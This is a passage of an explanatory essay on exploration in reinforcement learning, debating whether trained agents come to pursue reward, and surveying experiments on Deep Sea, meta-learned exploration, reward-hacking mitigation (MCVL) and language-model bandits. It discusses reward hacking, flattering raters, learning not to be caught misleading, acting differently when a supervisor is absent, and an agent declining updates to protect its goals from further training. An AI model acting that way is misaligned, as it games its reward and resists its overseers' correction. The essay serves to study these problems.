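Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that exploration has much effect on whether an agent pursues reward. He argues that unless designers make an extraordinary effort to perfect the reward, the action that earns the most reward will very often differ from the one that best accomplishes the task, even when the agent is doing roughly what they intended. For example, an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the raters will score highest than by working out which answer is best. If so, the agent doesn't have to explore anything unusual to learn that it gets more reward by pursuing reward than by pursuing the task.

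Christiano grants that avoiding exploration could matter if reward and task matched almost perfectly except in a few extreme cases, such as an AI seizing control of its reward. So whether it matters depends largely on how often an agent encounters situations where the reward does not reflect how well it did the task.

Suppose that in 1 per cent of episodes the raters prefer a flattering answer to a better one, and the agent's ordinary variation is enough to produce the flattering answer. Over 10,000 episodes, this gives 100 updates in favour of flattery. With a learning rate of 0.1, those updates remove 99.997 per cent of the difference between the agent's initial estimate of flattery's value and the reward flattery brings. Even with a learning rate of 0.01, they remove 63 per cent.

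Now suppose that the gap lies behind one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, like the treasure in the boat example. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent that chooses at random has about a 99 per cent chance of never completing the sequence, and so never getting an update.

Deliberate avoidance helps surprisingly little against the common gap. The agent has to recognise nearly every case:

| Share of flattery cases avoided | Updates in 10,000 episodes | Share of the difference learned (learning rate 0.1) |
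|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 10 | 65% |
| 99% | 1 | 10% |

If raters favour flattery a little in every episode, the agent could avoid the gap completely only by not answering at all.

The figure for the rare gap applies only to an agent that explores by chance. A planner with a good model of the world could plan all 20 moves, so it needs a reason not to make them. Some researchers expect capable agents to explore creatively and find ways of wireheading much more readily than random agents do, just as people have kept inventing new ones.

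It is also unclear what the agent learns from a hundred updates. It might learn to flatter in the situations where flattery worked, or it might learn the general strategy of working out what brings reward and doing that, which also covers gaps it has not yet encountered. Christiano expects training to produce the general strategy, at least in systems that understand the world well, because it performs better and gradient descent tends to find what performs better. Turner objects that this gives a reason to expect the result without explaining how training produces it from a network that does not yet think about reward.

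Christiano points out that one could say the same about GPT-3, which had to get from statistical associations between words to something like their meanings. Turner answers that GPT-3's training gives the network the right output each time and adjusts it directly towards that output, which reinforcement learning does not do. On evolution, Christiano thinks people do want children and grandchildren who thrive, and would want this more if selection continued.

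Turner himself describes how varied training could favour the general strategy. If an agent trains on 100 tasks for 100 episodes each, computations specific to one task get at most 100 updates, while computations about reward could get 10,000. He adds that the same training selects equally strongly for agents that simply do all the tasks.

Even an agent that learns the general strategy may care about reward only over a short horizon. If training scores each episode separately, it never reinforces attempts to gain reward in other episodes. An agent could still generalise from reward now to reward at any time, but this would be an extra step. Similarly, a person who came to care about genetic fitness would not normally care about the fitness of other species too. Turner's definition compares reward with the task but does not specify how far ahead the agent counts reward.

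### Whether training can favour the task

Byrnes accepts that, other things being equal, training favours the goal that earns more reward. But other things may not be equal. He gives the example of regularisation, which adds pressures to training besides reward, such as a penalty on large network weights.

Suppose a network that pursues the task earns an average of 0.99 per episode, and one that pursues reward earns 1.00 because it collects an extra reward of 1 in one episode out of a hundred. If the second network is more complicated and incurs an extra regularisation penalty of 0.02, training favours the first by 0.01. If the extra reward is available in five episodes out of a hundred, the advantage of pursuing reward grows to 0.05 and outweighs the penalty. Regularisation can therefore protect the intended goal when the gap in reward is small, provided that goal is the simpler one.

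Byrnes doubts that the intended desire is usually simpler than the unintended one. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he compares a desire not to mislead people with a desire not to be caught misleading them. Both require the agent to track what people believe, so neither is clearly simpler. He is fairly sure that an agent would first learn the desire not to be caught, because people get visibly annoyed when they catch someone misleading them. The agent would then be learning the wrong desire from the first update, so stopping training early would not help. His reply to Christiano therefore shows that pursuit of reward is not inevitable, but gives designers little reason to expect the agent to learn the goal they intended.

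### A learner inside the network

Gwern disputes Turner's claim even for policy gradients, where it should be strongest. He argues that a training method with no world model and no planning can still produce a network that plans for reward.

His example starts with a choice between two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network with no input and no memory is trained with REINFORCE and learns to choose left. If the trainer then freezes the network and swaps the rewards, it keeps choosing left forever. The network has learned a habit of choosing left and does not pursue reward.

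Then the trainer uses the same algorithm on a recurrent network, which has a memory. The trainer gives the network its past rewards as input and swaps the levers from time to time during training. This network still adapts after its weights are frozen. When the levers swap, it fails a few times and then switches levers. It has learned how to learn which lever is good, and its choices are close to those of a Bayesian planner that knows swaps can happen.

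A version with noisy rewards shows why the agent waits before switching levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the agent starts 99 per cent sure that it is on the good one. Each failure is four times as likely on the bad lever, so it multiplies the odds that the levers have swapped by four. After three failures in a row the odds are 64 to 99, and the agent should stay. After four they are 256 to 99, and it should switch. If the trainer also gives the network a signal showing which lever is good, Gwern expects it to learn to follow the signal and switch without a single failure.

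The reverse can also happen. Running a planner takes a lot of computation, so training may replace it with a rule that needs little, such as switching after five failures. Gwern concludes that algorithms cannot be sharply divided into those that produce reward-pursuing agents and those that don't. Whether an algorithm produces such an agent depends on the network, the environment, the data and how long training lasts.

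In a reply to Gwern about systems that plan explicitly, Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from searching through possible futures and scoring them by reward. He does not accept this for AlphaZero as a whole, because its search relies on a learned estimate of who is winning. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because a search can use both predicted and actual results. The original AlphaGo, for example, averaged a learned estimate with the results of games that it played out quickly to the end.

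Gwern's example shows that policy gradients can produce an agent that plans for reward. Turner allows that reward can be an agent's target and denies only that it will be by default. The lever network is also a limited test of his definition. Pulling the correct lever is both the network's whole task and its way of getting reward, so the example can't show whether it would choose reward over the task. The result also depends on the levers swapping during training. Without the swaps, a habit of choosing left would have scored just as well.

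### Whether one failure can cancel another

In 2026 Byrnes discussed Turner's views with a critic who found little reassurance in imperfect learning. The critic argued that people design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward, so if perfect learning would produce a harmful agent, we would have to be very lucky for imperfect learning to produce one that was both good and highly capable.

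Byrnes mostly agreed, but thought wireheading might be an exception. Suppose an agent could get the maximum reward through a long sequence of actions that ends with hacking into its own memory. Its designers don't want this, so the high reward is a mistake in the reward function. But the agent is extremely unlikely to find the sequence by chance. By the time it is clever enough to work it out, it may also be able to protect its goals by declining to try it, as Byrnes does with cocaine. The agent then never learns to want the hack, so its incomplete exploration, itself a failure, prevents the mistake in the reward function from doing harm.

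The critic asked why the agent wouldn't find the sequence, since reinforcement learning is not random. Byrnes replied that the answer depends on the algorithm, the environment and how the agent explores, and that he was making only the weak claim that such arguments are worth considering.

The critic's main objection is that avoiding wireheading does nothing to select good goals. Suppose a flawed reward function agrees with what people want in every training situation but differs elsewhere. The training data then fit both, and the network's inductive biases determine which one the agent learns. If those biases favor simple goals, the agent is less likely to learn what people want, because human preferences are complicated and "make these bits of the input large" is simple. The critic thinks it wildly optimistic even to assume that the two agree throughout training. An agent that avoids wireheading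 probably fails in some other way, which may be as bad or worse. The critic compares it to a rocket aimed at the Moon, which a faulty navigation system makes no more likely to land on Mars.

This seems right, but Byrnes meant avoidance as one ingredient of a plan, not as a source of good goals, and he said he had no complete plan. Avoiding wireheading is a way for an agent that already has good goals to keep them. The critic's argument shows that the hard part, getting good goals into the agent, remains, but it does not show that avoidance is worthless.

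They also disagreed about what the drug example shows. Byrnes thinks the kind of reinforcement learning he believes the brain uses can explain it. The critic finds it more plausible that people reason about their own learning, somewhat like an agent that has learned to approximate Bayes-optimal planning with a prior that favours simple worlds. Such an agent can treat addiction, or any harmful change in its goals, as a trap, and whether it declines to try the drug then depends on its prior.

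One difficulty for the trap model is that an agent that counts only the reward it receives would not see wireheading as a trap if it expected the reward to last. To see it as one, the agent would need either a reason to expect the reward to stop, such as its designers intervening, or a goal other than the reward signal. If it needs another goal, the trap model, like Byrnes's account, needs an explanation of how the agent came to have it.

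### Good goals and bad goals

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses the name "exploration hacking" for something similar to deliberate incomplete exploration. Byrnes considers the name misleadingly negative because designers may welcome the behaviour.

A simple calculation shows when designers should want it. Suppose that, when an agent becomes able to protect its goals, these are the intended ones with probability q. If it does not protect them, further training corrupts good goals with probability w and corrects bad ones with probability c. The agent then ends up with good goals with probability q(1 − w) + (1 − q)c. If it protects them, the probability stays at q. Protection is better for the designers if

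q > c/(c + w).

With w = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the threshold is one third:

| Chance that goals are good at the start (q) | Good at the end, without protection | Good at the end, with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The better designers are at correcting mistakes, the less they should want an agent to protect its goals. But if their reward function is so flawed that further training mostly does damage, it may be better for even an agent with doubtful goals to keep them.

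*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats this as part of a wider trade-off. Each update brings the agent's desires closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the agent may learn after enough updates to force people to approve by kidnapping their families. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and it results in specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the letter of its reward function in a way its designers did not want. Too few updates leave the agent with whatever desires it happened to pick up early.

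Designers could switch off updates to the agent's desires after a while and let it go on learning facts. Byrnes thinks this is too crude, and looks for ways to block some updates and allow others. An agent that avoids certain experiences is itself blocking some updates and allowing others. Designers could also find the agent's concept of something like human flourishing, manually make it a very strong desire, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong.

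A third way is to let the reward depend on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes believes human compassion works partly like this. The brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are present. When they are absent, it keeps using that ability but stops updating it. Someone who could secretly benefit from hurting a distant stranger therefore still feels bad about it, and does not gradually learn that hurting absent people is rewarding.

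Blocking updates also causes problems. Byrnes considers the dependence on early experience a minor one. The major one is that concepts such as flourishing or helpfulness are loose bundles of associations, and new technology or ideas can separate associations that used to go together. He gives the example of whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith helps them. A person facing a hard case considers it from several angles and notices how each one feels, so their social instincts keep guiding the concept. An agent that never had those instincts, and whose desires no longer update, has no comparable guide. It might decide almost at random, or come to dislike every option and do nothing.

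One reader of the essay objected that language models such as Claude Opus already reason sensibly about fairly unusual moral cases, and that people also learn much of their morality from culture. Utilitarian concern for distant strangers, for example, would have seemed unnatural to almost everyone before the eighteenth century. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection, saying that strange science-fiction scenarios are not really new to a language model because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He expects the trouble to come with changes as large as those between ancient Egypt and today, but admits that his pessimism about how badly an agent would then go wrong is more of a hunch than an argument.

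## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

Most of the arguments so far rest on calculations or thought experiments, but researchers have tested parts of them on artificial agents. Some agents now solve tasks that need fifty coordinated steps before any reward appears, and some networks have learned to explore without an exploration rule. The designers of one agent programmed it to avoid learning from certain experiences because of what it would do afterwards.

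### Deep Sea

The standard test of long-horizon exploration is the boat problem described earlier, called Deep Sea. On an N by N grid, the boat must move right on all N steps to reach the chest, and each move right carries a small penalty. The action that moves the boat right varies across the grid, so a simple rule such as "always take action 2" doesn't work.

This scrambling matters because, according to *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), networks with ordinary random starting weights often favour the correct action in the standard variant before they have learned anything, which makes some algorithms look better than they are.

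Osband and colleagues tested RLSVI, which follows one randomly drawn value function for a whole episode, on grids of different sizes N. They counted the task as learned once the average regret per episode had fallen to 0.5. When the agent stored a separate value for every square and action, the number of episodes needed grew roughly as N⁵, in line with their theory. When it used features that could express the correct values, the number grew roughly as N², but they had designed those features for the task. After they added random errors to the features, RLSVI still worked with small errors but not large ones.

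Neural networks do not come with such features. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained an ensemble of networks and used one of them to choose the actions in each episode. The ensemble alone did not scale to large grids. Until one of the networks reaches the treasure, they all train on data without rewards, so they all learn to predict that there is no treasure. Adding a fixed random network to each member kept their predictions different for unvisited squares, and learning time then grew roughly as N³.

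The growth rates matter more than the episode counts, because the experiments used different networks and different definitions of success:

| Agent | Growth in episodes | Increase from N = 20 to N = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2ᴺ | about 1,050,000 times |
| RLSVI with a table of values | about N⁵ | 32 times |
| Ensemble with random priors | about N³ | 8 times |
| RLSVI with suitable features | about N² | 4 times |
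| Vashishtha's single network | about N¹·⁴⁵ | 2.7 times |

The last row comes from *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026). Before each episode, the agent generates 50 transitions between random squares, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. It trains its network on a mixture of these and real memories, then uses that network to choose its actions for the whole episode. The invented rewards make the network optimistic where the agent has little real data. Their influence fades as the agent encounters surprising outcomes, such as the treasure.

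On a grid of size 20, this agent settled on the optimal policy in all ten runs, after 602 episodes on average. An ensemble of 20 networks with random priors took 5,210 episodes. A standard deep Q-network with random exploration never found the treasure in ten runs of 10,000 episodes, consistent with the earlier calculation for random choices. The first agent also failed in all ten runs when Vashishtha removed the invented transitions. At size 50, where random search would need about 10¹⁵ episodes, the full method with a larger network took 1,925.

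*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) also relies on optimism. It sets a high baseline for the agent's values and gradually removes it over roughly the first half of training. The agent reliably solved grids up to size 50 and occasionally up to size 70.

These agents still learn slowly compared with the ideal planner, which needs 10.5 episodes on average at size 20. But that planner starts with complete information about the grid, except for which action is which and what the chest contains.

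Another limitation of Deep Sea is that an agent can score perfectly without being able to recognise an experiment it should not try. In the original version, the chest was as likely to hold a bomb as a treasure, but later experiments usually put a treasure there, so an agent is always right to be optimistic about it. Even a bomb would lower the agent's return in only one episode.

### Finding the reward and keeping it

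An agent can also find the treasure but fail to learn from it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) ran three learning algorithms on Deep Sea grids of size 12, 14 and 16, with 15 runs for each combination and about 12,000 episodes per run. At size 14, the A2C algorithm reached the treasure at least once in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate in the final part of training was zero.

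Whether an agent discovers the goal depends largely on luck. On a size-14 grid, an agent acting at random reaches the goal on average once in 16,384 episodes, so it has about a 52 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 12,000. A2C, a policy-gradient method, makes successful actions somewhat more likely after each batch of experience. A single success probably changes the fourteen choices too little for the agent to repeat it, while the penalty for moving right keeps making that move less likely. At size 16, none of the three algorithms had any success at the end of training.

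This bears on the dispute about whether agents learn to pursue reward. An agent that once stumbles on a way to hijack its reward may not learn to seek it out, even if the agent doesn't try to protect its goals. How much it learns from one success depends on its algorithm. Vashishtha's agent, which stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly, settled on the best policy within about 200 episodes of first finding the treasure.

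### Networks that learn to explore

People designed the exploration method in all the successful agents above, but meta-learning lets training produce it. Designers train a network on many related tasks, such as mazes with different layouts, and score it on how well it does over several attempts at each one. The network can then learn to investigate a new task early, which leads to more reward later.

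Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) introduced an influential version in *RL²*. Their network receives its previous action and reward as inputs, and its memory lasts through all the episodes of one task and is wiped when the task changes. Training maximises total reward across those episodes, so a loss in the first can be outweighed by a gain in the second. The trained network did about as well as purpose-built algorithms on small bandit problems, but noticeably worse than the Gittins index with 50 arms and 500 pulls. In mazes it usually found the target faster on its second attempt, though it sometimes seemed to forget where the target was.

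*VariBAD*, by Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2020), gives the network a closer equivalent to an explicit belief. One part of the system learns, by predicting rewards and transitions, to compress the agent's experience into a probability distribution over the tasks it might be facing. The policy receives this distribution along with the current state, so it acts on an approximation of the hyperstate from Bayesian planning. In a small grid with a hidden goal, the agent searched systematically and did not return to squares it had ruled out, which is close to what a Bayes-optimal agent would do.

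Both agents get their foresight from training, which reinforced early exploration because later rewards counted in the score. Neither agent calculates the value of information when it acts. The network in *RL²* turns its memory directly into an action, and *VariBAD* uses its predictions to form beliefs, not to search through simulated futures.

Changing the horizon would reveal the difference between a planner and a trained network. In the two-option example, a planner tries the unknown option with a hundred rounds left but not with ten. A network trained only on hundred-round tasks would probably try it in both cases. It could learn to respond as the planner does if its designers varied the number of rounds during training and included the number remaining in its input.

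### When exploring costs reward first

Training for total reward can also lead a network not to explore, even when exploring would increase that reward. Norman and Clune (2023) identified this problem in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. Exploration increases total reward only if the agent uses what it finds well enough to make up for the reward it loses while exploring, and a network at the start of training has not yet learned to do this.

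The two-option example shows how this happens. Trying the unknown option costs 0.5 in the first round, and a good result is worth an extra 0.4 in each of the 99 remaining rounds. Suppose the network always returns to the safe option after a bad result, but takes advantage of a good one only with probability q. The trial then changes its expected total by

99 × 0.1 × 0.4 × q − 0.5 = 3.96q − 0.5.

Exploring produces a net gain only if q is above about 13 per cent. A new network with q = 5 per cent loses 0.3 by exploring, while a fully trained network would gain 3.46. Training therefore pushes the new network towards the safe option. Once it stops exploring, it gets no more practice at using good results, so q stays low.

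First-Explore avoids this by training two policies. The exploit policy learns to maximize its reward in one episode, given a record of earlier episodes of the same task. The explore policy gets credit only for how much its episodes help the exploit policy afterwards, so it is not penalized for giving up reward. After training, the designers choose how many episodes to spend exploring before switching to the exploit policy.

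Norman and Clune tested First-Explore on bandits and on rooms with hidden rewards and penalties, among other tasks. When exploring meant giving up reward in the early episodes, it earned considerably more total reward than methods such as *RL²* and *VariBAD*, which tended not to explore.

The explore policy in this solution ignores the reward it loses, so it has no incentive to avoid a harmful action if the result is informative. Choosing the number of exploratory episodes limits the total loss on average, but it does not train the policy to avoid a particular dangerous action. The method suits simulators and other settings where the environment resets.

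### Exploration from a greedy objective

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) studied how little is needed for exploration to emerge in agents trained only to maximise reward, with no bonus for novelty or uncertainty. They expected exploration to appear under three conditions: tasks have a structure that repeats, so that what the agent learns remains useful; the agent has a memory of what it has tried; and training gives early actions credit for rewards that come much later.

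Experiments on bandits and grid worlds supported the idea that exploration requires repeating structure in the task and memory in the agent, since it disappeared when either was missing. Training on future reward was not always necessary, because some agents still explored when training counted only immediate reward.

Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to a "pseudo-Thompson Sampling" effect. When the agent has little experience of a task, its value estimates vary like random draws from the values it considers plausible. It picks the option with the highest estimate, which is sometimes one it has hardly tried. This looks like planned exploration, although the agent was not trained to value information.

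The earlier example of the hundred doors, where reading a sign gives no reward but reveals the right door, would help distinguish the two. An agent trained only on immediate reward might try different doors but has no reason to read the sign. An agent that reads it has learned to give up reward for information, whether or not it plans explicitly.

### Live trials on a video platform

Outside simulations, even the people running a system can find it hard to see the benefit of exploration. A video platform that recommends only the kinds of videos people are known to like gets the most viewing today, but its operators never learn which new videos are good. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, using live experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users.

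The usual way to test a change, giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest, is misleading for exploration because both groups benefit from what is discovered. Suppose that showing unfamiliar videos lowers viewing by 1 per cent among the users who see them, but the good videos discovered this way later raise everyone's viewing by 2 per cent. The exploring group ends up 1 per cent above where it started and the control group 2 per cent above. The comparison shows a loss of 1 per cent, although exploration increased viewing in both groups.

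Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. Each group of users could see only its own share of the videos, so one group's discoveries could not benefit the other. They found that setting aside space for new and little-watched videos helped more of them attract an audience. In a separate experiment, they withheld part of the catalogue from some users and found that this made their experience worse over time. Together, the experiments link exploration to a long-term benefit that ordinary tests had missed or even measured as a loss.

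The evidence is indirect because no single experiment followed every step from exploration to user satisfaction. It was also the engineers, rather than the recommender, who judged that exploration's long-term benefits were worth the immediate losses, and they built exploration into the system.

### Exploring only when it is worth the price

A large platform has far more videos than it could ever test properly. In such cases, exploring until the uncertainty is gone uses up all the available time. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Exploration*, proposes an agent that tries an alternative only if

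expected improvement × surprisal ≥ λ.

Expected improvement is how much better the alternative could be than the current best option, averaged over what the agent considers possible, with worse outcomes counting as zero. Surprisal measures how unlikely the agent's normal policy is to choose the alternative, capped at 10. The coefficient λ was 0.1 in the experiments.

For an untried option whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expected improvement on a current best of v is (1 − v)²/2. When surprisal is at its limit, the agent stops trying new options once v exceeds about 0.86. Six successes in a row are enough to stop it, because they raise the predicted success rate to 7/8. If the next attempt fails, the prediction falls to 7/9 and the agent becomes willing to try new options again.

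Posterior sampling, by contrast, keeps choosing new options even when it has one that works 90 per cent of the time, because with 900 untried options the highest of its random draws for them averages about 0.999. In tests with 1,000 rounds, the two methods performed about equally well with 10 options, but posterior sampling fell far behind with 1,000 options. Osband also applied an approximate version of the rule to Deep Sea with the same settings. This version did at least as well as posterior sampling at every size he tested, so a rule that limits exploration can still allow long sequences of exploratory steps.

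This agent skips exploration when the likely gain is too small, as the ideal planner does when few rounds remain, but it does not calculate how many rounds are left. The designer sets the price, and Osband describes the fixed-price version as a heuristic for limited budgets. The rule also has no term for harm other than a low reward, or for changes in the agent's goals.

### An agent that refuses some updates

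Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent that considers how an experience would change it. Their method, MCVL, evaluates each possible update by the agent's current values, as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does. It extends standard algorithms that learn from stored experience.

The agent first trains on experience that contains no reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the observed reward while making the intended performance worse. From this it learns a value function and a model that predicts rewards. It then enters the full environment, where the reward has a flaw it can exploit. For each new transition, it does the following:

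1. It compares the reward it received with the reward its model predicted. If they are close, it stores the transition and carries on.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without.
3. It simulates how each copy would behave from the start of the task, and scores the results with its present reward model and value function.
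4. If the copy with the transition scores at least as high as the other, the agent stores the transition and can learn from it. Otherwise it discards the transition and the environment resets.

The score for a simulated run of n steps is

G = Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where the sum runs over the first n steps, R is the learned reward model and Q the learned value function. Both stay frozen while the agent compares the two copies, so the surprising reward cannot influence the judgement.

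Suppose the agent in the earlier fruit example picks a random fruit on 5 per cent of days and so eventually tastes a blueberry. The reward of 10 is far from what it predicted, which triggers the check. The copy that learns from the taste eats blueberries from then on, and scores 19.8 over 99 days by the agent's present values. The other copy keeps eating raspberries and scores 99, so the agent discards the experience. It will still taste a blueberry by chance on about one day in forty, but will never come to prefer them.

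### What happened in the tests

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks:

| Task | Intended goal | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell pays 5, but using it repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Crossing is penalised only when a supervisor is present |
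| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes everything look like watered tomatoes |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds, not rocks | A switch makes rocks pay 10 instead of −1 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small area pays 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Running with the front close to the ground pays a bonus |

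They ran each task ten times and compared the agent with an "Oracle" that trained on the intended reward. The ordinary algorithms learned to exploit the flaws. MCVL's final performance was comparable to the Oracle's in all seven tasks. In a version of Box Moving where the extra reward did not conflict with the goal, the MCVL agent accepted every transition and learned the best policy, so it does not reject transitions just because they are unexpected.

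However, a simpler safeguard did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the first stage of training and let the agent learn from its predictions, without checking individual transitions. This agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs ended below the worst Oracle run. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but that comparison was unfair because MCVL had a model of the world that the bucket could not distort. The clearest evidence that the check is needed therefore comes only from Absent Supervisor.

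The check works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. In Box Moving, comparing the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking. One step barely changes behaviour, and by the time it does change, the value function and reward model already favour the hack. The standard grid-world setting used 5,000 training steps for each copy. The person in Byrnes's argument needs similar foresight, since someone who considers only the effect of one cigarette has little reason to refuse it.

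### Costs and clean data

With the standard grid-world settings, one check takes 10,000 training steps and 1,200 simulated moves. The agent limits this computation by checking only surprising rewards. In the robot tasks, total training time still rose from 75 to 135 minutes for Reacher, from 68 to 206 for Ant and from 65 to 272 for HalfCheetah.

The method also depends on its first stage of training. Without clean data, it did no better than the ordinary algorithm in Box Moving. After 300 training steps in a safe version of the task, all runs avoided the hack. For the robots, data from random movements was enough, because random movements rarely trigger the flaws. In the grid worlds, random exploration finds the flaws quickly, so the designers had to know what the flaws were and build versions of the worlds without them.

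Small changes between the safe and full versions could weaken the protection. In Absent Supervisor, raising the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, but the agent rejected harmful transitions less consistently.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the scores are always within ε of the true value of each copy's behaviour, the agent rejects every update that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. But small errors can accumulate over a simulation. With their discount factor of 0.95 and 30 simulated steps, an error of 0.01 in each predicted reward can shift the score by up to 0.16, before counting errors in the value function. The check can also preserve an existing error in what the agent values. For example, if the designers of the fruit agent had wanted blueberries all along, the agent would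 have discarded the experience that could have corrected it.

MCVL shows that an algorithm can predict how an experience would change an agent and use the agent's current values to decide whether to allow the change. But people wrote this rule into the algorithm, and the agent did not discover or choose it. The rule also does not change the agent's exploration policy. The agent still tries the flawed action, receives the reward, and only then refuses to learn from it. In deliberate incomplete exploration, the agent would foresee the change and avoid the action. To test for that, researchers would need an agent that controls its own exploration and can predict its own updates, with no built-in rule for refusing them.

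## Experiments with language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that its network computes. It can explore in two ways. While working on a task, it can try something unfamiliar and use the result later in the same task. Its weights, the network's learned parameters, stay fixed, so anything it finds out lasts only while it remains in the context window, the text the model can currently read. During reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or a person scores them, and an update changes the weights. Here, exploring means writing answers that differ from each other.

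### Bandit problems in a prompt

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested exploration within the context window by describing a bandit problem to language models in words. One of five buttons gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four did so with probability 0.4. In every round, the model received the description, the total number of rounds and the results so far, and then chose a button. The paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which companies have long since replaced, so its results are now mostly of historical interest. Later studies have adopted its measure of failure, the "suffix failure", which occurs when the agent never picks the best button after a certain round. The table sets that round at the halfway point of 100-round runs.

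| Agent | Runs | Never picked the best button in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 50% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, with random sampling of its output | 10 | 40% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 10 | 0% |
| Greedy | 1,000 | 48% |
| UCB | 1,000 | 2% |
| Posterior sampling | 1,000 | 1% |

The greedy agent tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward. With probability 0.4, the best button gives no reward on its trial. With probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87, at least one of the others gives a reward. If both happen, the agent never returns to the best button, because that button's average is 0 and the average of any button that has given a reward stays above 0. This alone makes the agent fail in 35 per cent of runs.

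GPT-4 failed about as often but was not greedy in this sense. With the basic prompt, it chose the button with the highest average in only about half of the rounds. It also failed in over 60 per cent of 20 runs in a test with 500 rounds, although a planner would explore more with more rounds ahead.

Total reward did not reveal the problem. Over 100 rounds, the median run with the basic prompt earned more than the median run of posterior sampling, because many basic-prompt runs happened to settle on the best button early and spent no more rounds on the others.

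Only one combination of model and prompt succeeded. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that suggested balancing exploration and exploitation, gave an average for each button instead of the list of results, and asked the model to reason before answering. Over 200 rounds, this version failed in 3 per cent of 40 runs, and in 12 per cent when it was given the raw list instead. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button and used those probabilities to draw its choice, it no longer abandoned the best button but pressed all five about equally often.

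### Later models

Language models still commit early in recent tests. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had a model delegate work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds, and ran the experiment 30 times. In most runs, the models chose the better agent in nearly every round or in almost none. They committed within the first few rounds, often to the worse agent, while the UCB algorithm concentrated on the better one.

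*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two problems, one where both options gave a reward 25 per cent of the time and one where they did so 75 and 25 per cent of the time. The models explored too little in both. Adding noise by raising the sampling temperature helped little and mainly changed how their behaviour looked.

A model also brings expectations from its training on text. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so one trial was enough to learn an option's value. They then changed only the options' names. The table shows the reward lost when the options were fields on a farm, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best field) to 1 (always choosing the worst). Choosing at random would lose 0.5 on average.

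| Agent | Random strings as names | "Highest" pays most | "Highest" pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the names were misleading, Qwen and OLMo did worse than chance on a problem they could have solved with three trials. Even if it is reasonable to expect a field called "Highest" to give the largest reward, the other two are worth checking because that takes only two more trials.

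Gemini mostly ignored the names here, although it lost 0.56 in a clothing task with misleading product descriptions. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences mean little. Explicitly instructing the models to explore made them try more options.

Subtracting 100 from every reward also made the models explore more. This changes 75, 50 and 25 to −25, −50 and −75 but leaves the differences between the options unchanged. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models evaluate rewards on a scale learned from their training data, where a negative number usually means something has gone wrong.

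### Choosing what to test

Reasoning at length before answering helps models use evidence more than it helps them collect it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a task with four buttons that light up red or green. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player gets between 2 and 15 unrewarded tests, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and must then name the unusual button.

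One red result raises the probability that the tested button is the unusual one from 0.25 to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.375, and a green result lowers it to about 0.06. The best strategy is to always test the available button most likely to be the unusual one. It succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games, compared with about 61 per cent for people and for the best models.

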